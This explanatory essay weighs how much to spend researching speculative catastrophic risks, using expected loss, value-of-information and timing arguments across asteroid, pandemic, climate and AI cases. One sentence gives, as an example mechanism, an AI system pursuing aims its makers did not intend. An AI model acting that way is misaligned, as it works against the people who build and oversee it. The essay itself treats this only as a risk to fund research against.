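# How much research a speculative catastrophic risk warrants before evidence arrives

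## What kind of danger is this, and what would research on it buy?

Governments and charitable funders sometimes have to decide how much to spend on studying a disaster that may never happen. An expert committee advising the US government was asked to find the "optimal approach" to detecting threatening asteroids and developing a way to push one off course. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the committee's report, concluded that nobody could define "optimal" to everyone's satisfaction, because there were too many variables and too many plausible ways to weigh them. The committee then considered a simpler question. Given a low risk over the next decade or so, "how much should the United States invest now?" It did not settle on one figure, but described what $10 million, $50 million and $250 million a year would each pay for. It called these three levels "somewhat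 arbitrary".

The same question comes up for any speculative catastrophic risk, meaning a possible disaster of very large scale with a plausible mechanism but little or no direct evidence. The US Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and reserves the term existential risk for outcomes that would mean human extinction. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It gives likelihoods only "where feasible". Researchers can calculate a rate from past events for some of these hazards, but others have no past events to count.

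### Known rates, unknown dates and no precedent

Asteroids are the best understood of these dangers. By December 2026 astronomers knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's, according to ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). Craters and telescope counts together show how often objects of each size hit the Earth. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, estimated that impacts big enough to ruin harvests around the world happen once or twice per million years. At that rate, each person has roughly a one in a million chance per year of dying in one. No such impact has happened in recorded history, so the evidence is indirect, but the rate is based on real counts. Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can also calculate where it will go.

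Pandemics have happened before, but nobody can predict what year the next one will come. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) drew on six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, which today would mean millions of people. The 1918 influenza killed far more, at least 1.1%. An insurance model they cite puts the chance of an outbreak on that scale at 0.5% to 1% in any year.

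A new technology has no record of past disasters and no orbit to calculate. People can describe a mechanism, such as an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, and experts can estimate how likely it is, but they have no count of past events on which to base the estimate. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* presents a study of solar flares, supervolcanoes, deadly pandemics and misaligned AI, and describes writing on catastrophes that have not yet occurred as "more speculative and less grounded in empirical observations". The study still ranks AI as most likely the gravest of the four, a ranking that has to rest on argument because there are no frequencies to compare.

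The rate can also change. RAND expects the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant over the coming decade while global catastrophic risk as a whole grows. A million years of craters is a decent guide to the next ten years of impacts, but if a technology is changing, ten years without a catastrophe are a much weaker guide to the decade that follows.

### Expected loss

People usually compare such dangers by expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do, normally stated per year. A disaster that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any given year and would cost $10 trillion has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Insurers use this kind of calculation to price policies.

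The $1 billion is roughly the most it would be worth paying each year to eliminate the danger entirely, not a proposed budget. The limit would be somewhat higher if people dread one enormous loss more than many small ones adding up to the same amount. A programme that lowered the probability by a tenth would reduce the expected loss by $100 million a year, so it would be worth up to that much annually. Each further dollar also usually achieves less than the one before.

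Real disasters come in many sizes, and the full calculation adds them all up. Fan and colleagues do this with what insurers call an exceedance probability function, r(*s*), which gives the chance that a pandemic worse than severity *s* strikes in a given year. If r(*s*) is 1%, a pandemic at least that bad comes once a century on average. The area under the whole curve is the expected severity per year:

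expected severity = ∫₀^∞ r(*s*) d*s*

They measure severity in extra deaths per 10,000 people. Severe pandemics account for 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 each year, and moderate ones for only 0.05. In a 2015 world population of about 7.35 billion, the total of 0.98 gives the roughly 720,000 expected deaths a year that they report. About 95% of those deaths come from rare severe pandemics, so a planner who prepared only for a typical pandemic would miss nearly all of them. They use the same arithmetic to compare influenza with Ebola. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 killed about 11,300 people. A severe influenza pandemic might kill 2,500 times as many, but it is much less likely in any one year.

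Morrison is wary of averages like these. A one in a million yearly risk of death by asteroid averages many years in which nobody dies that way with a rare year in which a billion people might. Morrison calls the average "meaningless to most people" and says society needs to know when and where the next impact will come. That seems right for asteroids, because astronomers can find this out, but the average may be the best figure available where they can't.

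### The price of a small risk

Most of the damage in these calculations is death, and adding deaths to dollar losses requires a price for each death. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death prevented. *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change* gives a simple example in which 10,000 people would each pay €200 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay €2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is €2 million.

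This does not put a price on any particular person, although *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) notes that readers often think it does. The numbers come from surveys that ask people what they would pay, and from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Many American calculations have used about $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

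When each life is valued that highly, deaths make up most of the loss. The $10 trillion disaster in the example above equals a million American deaths at $10 million each, before counting lost wages or ruined buildings. At the current official figure, about 700,000 deaths are enough. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in estimates for influenza pandemics. Earlier studies had mostly counted lost income, which averaged about $80 billion a year. Adding the value of the lives raised the expected loss to about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income, and lost income made up only 16% of that total.

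So the result depends heavily on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from small risks and which does not extend well to large ones. At $14.2 million, an American would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, which is believable. At the same rate, they would pay $1.42 million to avoid a 1 in 10 chance, which is more than most people have. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a COVID-19 modelling paper, therefore adjusts the value when yearly risks approach 1 in 100, and the risk in a true catastrophe would be much higher than that.

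The value also rises with income. Pega and colleagues put the global average at 3.76 million international dollars (a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries) and the American figure at 13.4 million. An estimate that applies the American figure to the whole world will therefore be about three and a half times as high as one that uses the average. Officials also don't have to use such a value at all. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped its longstanding practice of putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, and will consider only the costs to industry, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*.

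### Research, preparedness and mitigation

Spending figures need as much care as loss figures, because people often quote a figure for one kind of spending as if it were for another. Research is learning about a danger and its remedies. Preparedness is building the capacity to respond, such as vaccine stockpiles or evacuation plans. Mitigation is all spending that lowers the risk, including research and preparedness.

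Usage in the literature is looser. Morrison observes that for most natural hazards "mitigation" means planning for a disaster or coping with it afterwards, whereas for asteroids it can mean preventing the collision. "Preparedness" is even broader. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, an article on high-containment laboratories in Brazil, lists research and development among the investments that preparation needs, alongside workforce training, disease surveillance and stockpiles of vaccines and drugs. The total announced for pandemic preparedness may therefore include little money for research.

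Even a small budget can be hard to classify. In the 2010 committee's cheapest asteroid programme, $2 million of the $10 million a year is labelled "research", and the other $8 million pays for telescope surveys and radar. But surveys and radar are ways of learning about the danger, so by the definition above the whole $10 million is research. The programme's research share is therefore 20% or 100%, depending on the definition used. This confusion does more harm with larger sums. A good argument for spending $10 billion a year on mitigation doesn't justify a $10 billion research budget, since most of the money might be better spent on factories and hospitals.

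### What research can deliver

Early research can produce a better probability, a remedy, trained people, and warning signs to watch for.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how further observations can improve an estimate of risk. It is about 60 metres across, the size of the object that exploded over Siberia in 1908 with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. On 18 February 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 reached 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Six days later the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century, as Farnocchia (2026) notes in *Thermophysical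 characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

The rise before the fall was normal. Early observations leave a wide region of possible orbits. More observations shrink that region, and as long as the Earth remains inside it, the Earth takes up a growing share of it, so the probability of impact rises. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the probability collapses. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes this as the typical pattern. Had astronomers stopped looking on 18 February, governments would have been planning around a 3% chance of a collision that was never going to happen. Economists call the gain from avoiding such mistakes the value of information, meaning how much better a decision turns out, on average, because someone learned something before making it.

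Remedies take longer to develop. In 2005 Morrison wrote that nobody had the technology to deflect an asteroid and that essentially no money had gone into developing it. Since then NASA's DART spacecraft has crashed into Dimorphos, a body 151 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre reports that a European probe, Hera, reached the pair in November 2026 and sent back pictures of the damage. DART provided evidence that a deflection method works, though it protected nobody directly because Dimorphos was not a threat.

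The case for trained people rests more on judgement. The physicist Edward Teller argued for deflection tests partly because he thought the experience of planning one internationally would be invaluable in a real emergency. Morrison, who recounts this, also thought that probably very few people in disaster relief knew a large impact could come without warning.

Warning signs are useful when people agree on them in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network had a rule that a 1% chance of impact triggers a formal notice to the United Nations. Asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed that threshold on 27 January 2025, and the notice went out two days later. It was the first under a protocol more than a decade old (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). Because the threshold was already set, nobody had to argue about whether 1% was high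 enough to report while a frightening number was in the news.

Research on other hazards will give less definite results. Studying influenza can improve estimates of the odds of a pandemic and produce vaccines, but it will not tell us when the next one will come. With a new technology, even the odds may keep changing, because they depend on what people build. AI safety research (work on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and limiting the harm they could do) may therefore have to be justified more by the remedies, trained people and warning signs it produces than by a precise probability.

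### Two ways to be wrong

A funder can spend too little on a real danger, or too much on a false alarm, a suspected danger that proves absent or much smaller than feared. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* contains examples of both. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, vaccination paid for itself in the United States, but a similar policy in Australia led to substantial waste. In 2014, the public harshly criticized the late response to Ebola.

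Underspending on a real danger is easy to see afterwards, because people have died and there is usually an inquiry into who knew what. Overspending is harder to see. Unused vaccine doses can be counted, but the main loss from unnecessary research is the other work that the same money and scientists would have done, which nobody can identify.

The fact that a disaster hasn't happened yet also proves very little. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of a century passing without it is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or about 99%. A century without the disaster is therefore almost as likely as it would be if the danger did not exist. Even at 1% a year, more than a third of centuries would pass without it. Asteroid 2024 YR4 was unusual because a calculation could settle the matter within weeks.

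Spending that works can look unnecessary. Fan and colleagues give the example of malaria, which stops getting political attention as control programmes succeed and cases become rare. Some governments may have cut their efforts too soon as a result.

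## What is it worth to learn whether a danger is real?

Research on a possible danger costs money whether or not the danger exists, so a funder needs a way to judge what the answer is worth. Statisticians developed one around 1960, mainly for business problems such as whether to accept a shipment of parts that might be defective. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out the mathematics. The method's central idea is that information has value only if it could change someone's decision.

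Their method compares two situations. In one, a decision maker picks the action with the best average result, given what is already known. In the other, the decision maker learns the truth before choosing. The difference between the average results is the value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = E[max_*a* *u*(*a*, θ)] − max_*a* E[*u*(*a*, θ)]

Here *a* is the action, θ is the unknown truth, *u* is the payoff and E is an average over the possible truths, weighted by their probabilities. The two terms differ only in whether the decision-maker chooses after learning the truth or before. If the same action is best whatever the truth is, the terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

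Real studies can be wrong, so they provide sample information rather than perfect information. The decision maker sees a result, revises the probabilities and then chooses. The value of sample information is the average improvement this brings over choosing straight away, and it can never exceed the value of perfect information. Subtracting the cost of the study gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the net gain of sampling. The payoff doesn't have to be money. In one of their examples, a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug measures the payoff in patients cured.

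The decision theorist Ronald Howard described perfect information as the services of a clairvoyant in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson 1984). Real research can be worth at most as much as the clairvoyant would be. Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what its lowest rival will bid. The cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an average profit of about 0.28. Knowing its own cost would raise that profit by only 0.01, while knowing the rival's bid would double it.

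Information about the rival's bid is 27 times as valuable as information about the company's own cost, although the uncertainty is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival's bid can win the contract by bidding just below it. Knowing its own cost only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money. Howard thought the same reasoning applied to setting up a research laboratory. This reasoning suggests that a funder should look for the uncertainty that could change the decision, which may not be the largest one.

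### A 1% danger and a $200 billion programme

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, and that it will do $10 trillion of damage if it is. A government can spend $200 billion on a programme that would reduce the damage by 80%, or $8 trillion. The 1% covers the whole period the programme would protect, not a single year.

Without research, the programme isn't worth buying, because it costs $200 billion and its average benefit is 1% of $8 trillion, or $80 billion. Learning more about the size of the disaster might not change that. If the damage turned out to be $15 trillion, the average benefit would still be only $120 billion.

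Suppose the government could learn for certain whether the danger is real. In 99 cases out of 100 the answer would be no, and the government would do what it had already planned. In the remaining case it would buy the programme and be $7.8 trillion better off. Perfect information is therefore worth 1% of $7.8 trillion, or $78 billion. All of that value comes from the unlikely case in which the danger is real, so good research on a danger like this will usually find no threat and leave the government's decision unchanged.

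A real study makes mistakes. Say it detects a real danger 70% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no danger. In 10,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100. The study would detect 70 of those and miss 30. It would also give a false positive in 495 of the other 9,900. Of the 565 positive results, 70, or about 12%, would be correct.

After a positive result the programme has an average benefit of about $990 billion, so the government should buy it. After a negative result the probability falls to about 0.3% and the benefit to $25 billion, so it should not. The value of the study is then:

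(0.0070 × $8 trillion) − (0.0565 × $200 billion) = $56 billion − $11.3 billion ≈ $45 billion

The government should spend the $200 billion after a positive result, even though the odds are still about seven to one that the danger isn't real. The level of proof a government needs depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and here missing a real danger would do far more harm than funding a wasted programme. Many scientists would call the danger unproven, and they would be right by the usual standards of a journal article. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that most statistical practice treats .05 and .95 "with the same superstitious awe" that people usually reserve for the number 13.

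The study is worth $33 billion less than perfect information. About $23 billion of that comes from real dangers it misses and $10 billion from programmes bought after false alarms. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that this $33 billion is the most any further research could be worth. All these figures are upper limits. If a $1 billion study would give an equally good answer, there's no reason to pay $45 billion for one.

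The study's value also depends on when it finishes. If there is an even chance that it will finish too late for the programme to help, its value halves, to about $22 billion.

### Why a bigger risk can make a study worthless

If the probability of the danger is 10% and everything else is the same, the programme has an average benefit of $800 billion, so the government should buy it without waiting for research. A positive result from the study would only confirm this. A negative result would lower the probability to 3.4%, but the programme's average benefit would still be $271 billion, which is more than it costs. Neither result would change the decision, so the study is worth nothing, even though the danger is ten times as likely as before.

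The programme breaks even when the probability is 2.5%. That is where the decision is most in doubt, and where information is worth most.

| Probability that the danger is real | Best choice without research | Value of perfect information | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do not buy | $8 billion | $0 |
| 1% | Do not buy | $78 billion | $45 billion |
| 2.5% | Either | $195 billion | $127 billion |
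| 5% | Buy | $190 billion | $64 billion |
| 10% | Buy | $180 billion | $0 |

The study has value only when the probability of the danger is between about 0.2% and 7.5%. Perfect information keeps most of its value above the break-even point, because it could still save the government from buying an unnecessary programme. At a probability of 10%, this study misses too many real dangers for the government to skip the programme because of a negative result. A study that missed only 10% of real dangers instead of 30% would be worth $93 billion. Once a danger looks likely enough to act on, research is worth paying for only if it could reliably rule the danger out.

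The study's value drops to exactly zero partly because of the assumption that the government must buy the whole programme or none of it. Real governments can buy half, and might do so after a reassuring study. The study would then be worth something at 10%, though probably less than at 2.5%.

Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, shows how badly intuition can misjudge the value of information, even in a small commercial decision. An oil company expects a well to be worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million and a 31% chance of losing money. Perfect information would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. By Bickel's formula, the survey is worth about $0.83 million, rather than the roughly $2 million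 that the correlation might suggest, because the company already leans towards drilling and a weak signal would seldom change its decision. If the company had been undecided, the survey would have been worth half as much as perfect information.

Economists have proved that information is most valuable at the point of indifference, but only for simple choices like these. Bickel notes that many broader claims about the value of information have turned out to be false. For example, greater uncertainty does not always make information more valuable.

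### Choices that cannot be undone

So far the government has made its choice once, but often it can also wait. Waiting has a value of its own if one of the options is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by Henry the same year analysed decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. The owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, but can't get the wilderness back after developing it.

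In a hypothetical valley, a dam would earn $20 million in the next decade and $80 million after that. As wilderness, the valley is equally likely to be worth $180 million or $10 million, and the owner will learn which in ten years. Building now earns $100 million, while never building is worth $95 million on average, so an owner who ignored the chance to learn would build. But an owner who waits can keep the valley if it is worth $180 million, and otherwise build the dam and earn the remaining $80 million. Waiting is therefore worth $130 million on average, more than either building now or never building.

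The chance to learn raises the value of leaving the valley alone from $95 million to $130 million. The $35 million increase is the quasi-option value, the added value of keeping a choice open when more will be known later. The OECD notes that it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that it differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the valley, that value is $30 million, which is the $130 million minus the $100 million the owner would have earned from the dam without learning.

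Nobody can undo a catastrophe, which is a reason to act early. But acting early may also be irreversible, because a government can't recover $200 billion after spending it on specialised equipment. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as an investment of this kind. Quasi-option value can therefore favour acting early or waiting, depending on which mistake would be harder to reverse.

### Does the prospect of learning call for more caution?

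The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not put off precautions that are worth their cost merely because the science is unsettled. People often argue, however, that a government should put off costly precautions because scientists will soon know more. Economists have tried to work out which side is right.

Epstein found a general mathematical condition in 1980 for when the prospect of better information should change what people do today. The condition is hard to apply, and Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what it implies for goods that may prove harmful as they accumulate, such as fossil fuels. In their model, a society chooses how much to consume now (*c*₁) and later (*c*₂):

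max over *c*₁ of: *u*(*c*₁) + E_*y*[ max over *c*₂ of E( *v*(*c*₂ − *x*(δ*c*₁ + *c*₂)) | *y* ) ]

The functions *u* and *v* measure how much people benefit from consumption in each period. The unknown *x* is the harm per unit of consumption, δ is the share of today's consumption that remains harmful later, and *y* is what scientists discover between the two periods. The question is whether a more informative *y* should reduce today's consumption, *c*₁.

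The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how careful people are today. Society will be able to adjust later consumption to the true danger, so people expect to be better off on average and have less reason to hold back now. But the future also becomes more variable, because people will take more of the risk after good news and less after bad news. People who save more when their future is uncertain, a tendency economists call prudence, will respond by being more careful today.

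For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of harm, Gollier and colleagues found that caution is the better choice if prudence (*P* = −*v*‴/*v*″) is more than twice risk aversion (*A* = −*v*″/*v*′). Economists often assume that aversion to risking a given share of wealth *w* is the same however large *w* is, and describe it with a single number, γ. Then *A* = γ/*w* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*w*, so the condition *P* > 2*A* becomes γ < 1. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not show whether the condition holds.

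In their simulations, the effect of learning on today's consumption depends heavily on γ. With γ at 0.5, moving from no learning to the fastest learning they considered cuts today's consumption from 10 units to 4. If society also cannot remove the harmful stock once it has built up, consumption falls below 2. With γ at 1, learning has no effect on today's consumption unless that constraint takes effect. With γ at 2, learning raises today's consumption, but adding the constraint makes the overall effect ambiguous.

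The prospect of better science does not by itself justify either delay or haste. The case for early precaution is strongest when delay would close off a remedy. Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, add that people may dislike not knowing the odds, which could be another reason for caution. They warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence for purposes including protectionism.

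### What climate economists calculated

Economists have done the most ambitious calculations of this kind for climate change. It is much better documented than a speculative catastrophic risk, but it involves a similar decision about how much to spend now against damage whose size nobody knows.

Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, used a model of the economy and climate with many uncertain quantities to study how much better policy would be if people learned the true values sooner. They estimated that each year of earlier knowledge was worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. About 75% of the value of better knowledge came from two quantities, the damage that warming would do and the cost of cutting emissions.

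Other estimates are far larger. Hope estimated that better information about the transient climate response alone would be worth $10 trillion (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2015). This is roughly how much the world will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide in the air has doubled. At Nordhaus and Popp's rate, learning everything 20 years earlier would be worth $20 billion to $40 billion, at most 1/250 of Hope's figure. The two studies measure different things, and one is almost two decades older. Even so, such a wide gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

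Uncertainty about a catastrophe may justify some early emissions cuts, even if the expectation of learning more leaves the size of those cuts about the same. Kousky and Cooke cite 1995 work by Manne and Richels in support of cutting some emissions early as a hedge against a catastrophic outcome. Gollier and colleagues cite earlier work by Manne and Richels, from 1992, along with a 1994 study by Nordhaus, as finding that the prospect of learning had little or no effect on what to do now. They suggest this may be because many such models set γ at 1 and leave out irreversibility, which in their own model is exactly the case where learning makes no difference to today's choice.

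Research can be valuable for the later decisions it informs, even if it has little effect on today's choice. A society might cut emissions by the same amount this decade whatever it expects to learn, then cut them very differently in the next decade once the results are in.

*The value of information about solar geoengineering and the two sided cost of bias* (a 2022 analysis) applied the method to a possible remedy, cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away. The benefits of research that reduced uncertainty about it might be more than a thousand times the cost of a large research programme. Most of those benefits came from reducing climate damage, not from allowing slower cuts in emissions. Too little confidence in the technology could also be as costly as too much. A ratio that high is plausible because research costs little compared with the damage from climate change, but it depends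 on governments using the technology if it works and not using it if it doesn't.

### Acting on the answer, and building a remedy

Every figure so far holds only if someone responds sensibly to the result. In the worked example, if the government would act on only one positive result in three, the study's value would fall from $45 billion to $15 billion. If it would never act, the study would be worth nothing. A funder might then achieve more by making sure officials agree beforehand on what they will do, as astronomers did with their 1% threshold for notifying the United Nations.

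Learning something for free can't leave a careful decision maker worse off on average, but a government under pressure after an alarming headline might overreact, which can make the study's value negative. Suppose the danger has a 0.1% chance of being real. A positive result raises that to only 1.4%, which is below the break-even point, so the government should ignore it. If it bought the programme anyway, the study would leave the country worse off by about $4.5 billion on average.

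The calculation also treats a dollar lost in a catastrophe as equal to any other dollar. Raiffa and Schlaifer warn that their additive method needs this to hold, at least roughly, over the whole range of outcomes. The assumption is reasonable for a shipment of parts but poor for a loss of $10 trillion. Risk aversion can noticeably change the value of information even in small decisions. When Bickel assumed that an oil company was risk-averse, the value of perfect information rose from $3.96 million to $4.90 million.

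The example also leaves out research that improves the remedy, because it fixes the programme at $200 billion for an 80% reduction in losses. Suppose engineers found a way to get the same protection for $50 billion. The programme's average benefit is $80 billion, so it would then be worth buying at once, and the discovery would be worth $30 billion even if it provided no evidence about whether the danger was real. NASA's DART mission was research of this sort, since it tested a way to deflect asteroids without providing information about whether one was coming.

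The two kinds of research overlap, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. If the cheaper, $50 billion programme were available, the study from the worked example would be worth about $23 billion instead of $45 billion, because the government would already be protected and would need the study only to avoid wasting money. The cheaper programme and the study are therefore worth about $53 billion together, rather than $75 billion.

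## Is it better to start research early or to wait?

A study can be worth its cost and still be worth postponing. A funder who thinks a danger is decades away could pay for research now, or invest the money and pay for more research later, when people understand the danger better. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out five considerations that bear on this choice. The paper is about people's working time, but the same points apply to a research budget.

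### Ord's five considerations

Nearsightedness is the difficulty of knowing, long before a danger arrives, which work will prove useful. It is the only one of the five considerations that favours delay. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It might turn out that AI was not the most serious danger, that self-improvement was not the part of AI that mattered, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Nobody could blame the researcher for failing to foresee this, but they would have done more good by starting later.

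One reason to start research early is course setting, which means working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing direction if it isn't. A field that trains specialists in one danger when it needs generalists wastes more careers with every year that passes. Research into whether a danger is real is a form of course setting, so Ord accepts that some specialist work has to come early.

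Self-improvement is another reason to start early. Ord uses the term for any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because there are more years to use it. Similarly, an organisation benefits more from better management, or from anything that makes it less likely to collapse, if the change comes early.

Another reason to begin soon is that early work can help the field grow. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and a field that expands too fast may drift from its aims or fall apart.

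Serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another, is another reason to start early. Builders cannot start the second storey of a skyscraper before they finish the first, however many of them are hired. Deep research may also need a long sequence of steps. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the examples in the business literature involved delays of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

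Ord concluded that people should build up the field first and leave most research on specific dangers for later. Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. These estimates depended on having plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts that Ord relied on, the median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Ord therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away.

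Doing research can also help build a field, so the two are harder to separate than the advice suggests. One reader replied in 2014 that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord himself notes in his caveats that early research can give a subject the academic standing it needs to grow.

### Why the first million buys the most

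*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) adds to Ord's list the fact that nobody knows when the danger will come. If it comes soon, people will have done little work to prepare. If research has diminishing returns, each extra year of work would then make more difference than it would after decades of preparation.

How quickly returns diminish depends on how hard the problem is, which is usually unknown. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt treats a research problem as having a fixed but unknown difficulty. Spending that amount solves the problem, and spending any less does not. Suppose the difficulty lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, and that each tenfold range between them is equally likely to contain it. The chance that a total of *z* is enough is then:

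P(*z*) = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

If solving a problem could take anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion, and each of the six tenfold ranges in between is equally likely, then each doubling of total spending adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success. This is because a doubling covers about 0.30 of a tenfold range (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30), and 0.30/6 is about 5%. Going from $1 million to $2 million costs $1 million, while going from $500 billion to $1 trillion costs $500 billion for the same 5 points.

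This pattern is called logarithmic returns. The value of one more dollar is the slope of the curve, 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*x*)), so it is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

| Total spent | Chance that this is enough | Percentage points added by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 5.0 |
| $10 million | 17% | 0.69 |
| $100 million | 33% | 0.072 |
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.0072 |
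| $10 billion | 67% | 0.00072 |

If $1 billion of work has not solved the problem, the difficulty must lie in one of the three remaining ranges, and the next doubling of spending has a 10% chance of success instead of 5%, though it still costs another $1 billion.

The argument applies to one-off problems whose difficulty is unknown even to within a factor of ten. It does not apply to projects such as giving every child a laptop, where the cost is roughly predictable. It also fails if part of the work has a known minimum cost, since spending less achieves nothing, or if a slow but certain method sets a maximum cost. Some problems may be unsolvable.

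Evidence from whole research fields fits the pattern fairly well. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, four times as many people produce twice as many first-rate contributors, so a new field can grow a lot before extra people add little. Cotton-Barratt notes that counting contributors is an uncertain way to measure progress.

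If research funding has logarithmic returns, the first money spent on a problem achieves the most per dollar, whenever it is spent. This would still be true in 2040 for a field that had received nothing by then. The argument for spending sooner therefore also has to assume that the danger might arrive before anyone else has done much.

### Preparing for an early arrival or a late one

Cotton-Barratt used this premise to compare two kinds of AI safety research. One prepares for roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 (*S*, for soon), and the other for its arrival in the 50 years after that (*L*, for later). The value of a little extra work on either is the probability *p* that the scenario happens, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves the problem. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to *n*/*r*, where *n* is how relevant work done now will prove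 to be and *r* is all the work the problem will ever receive before the deadline. The ratio of the two values is:

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates, and the medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. They thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as later arrival, but work aimed at it still came out about three times as valuable, mainly because they expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work. Nearsightedness, which is a reason to put off work on distant dangers, also raised the estimated value of work on early arrival, because people can see more clearly what will be useful against a near danger.

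This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore also tried the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and both efforts keep growing exponentially until the deadline. Anything that raises the total done so far by 1% then keeps it 1% higher for good, and under logarithmic returns a 1% boost is worth the same whatever the date. The amount of future work drops out, and what matters is *h*, the work already done, because adding 1% to a small effort is cheap:

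*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)

The medians here gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two results and drew only the weak conclusion that people should probably pay more attention to early arrival.

The conclusion has to be weak, because the inputs came from five to eight colleagues and only the estimates of probability followed a discussion.

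| Input | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival relative to later arrival | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work to early arrival relative to later arrival | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work on later arrival relative to early arrival | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Past work on later arrival relative to early arrival | 5 | 3 | 1 to 10 |

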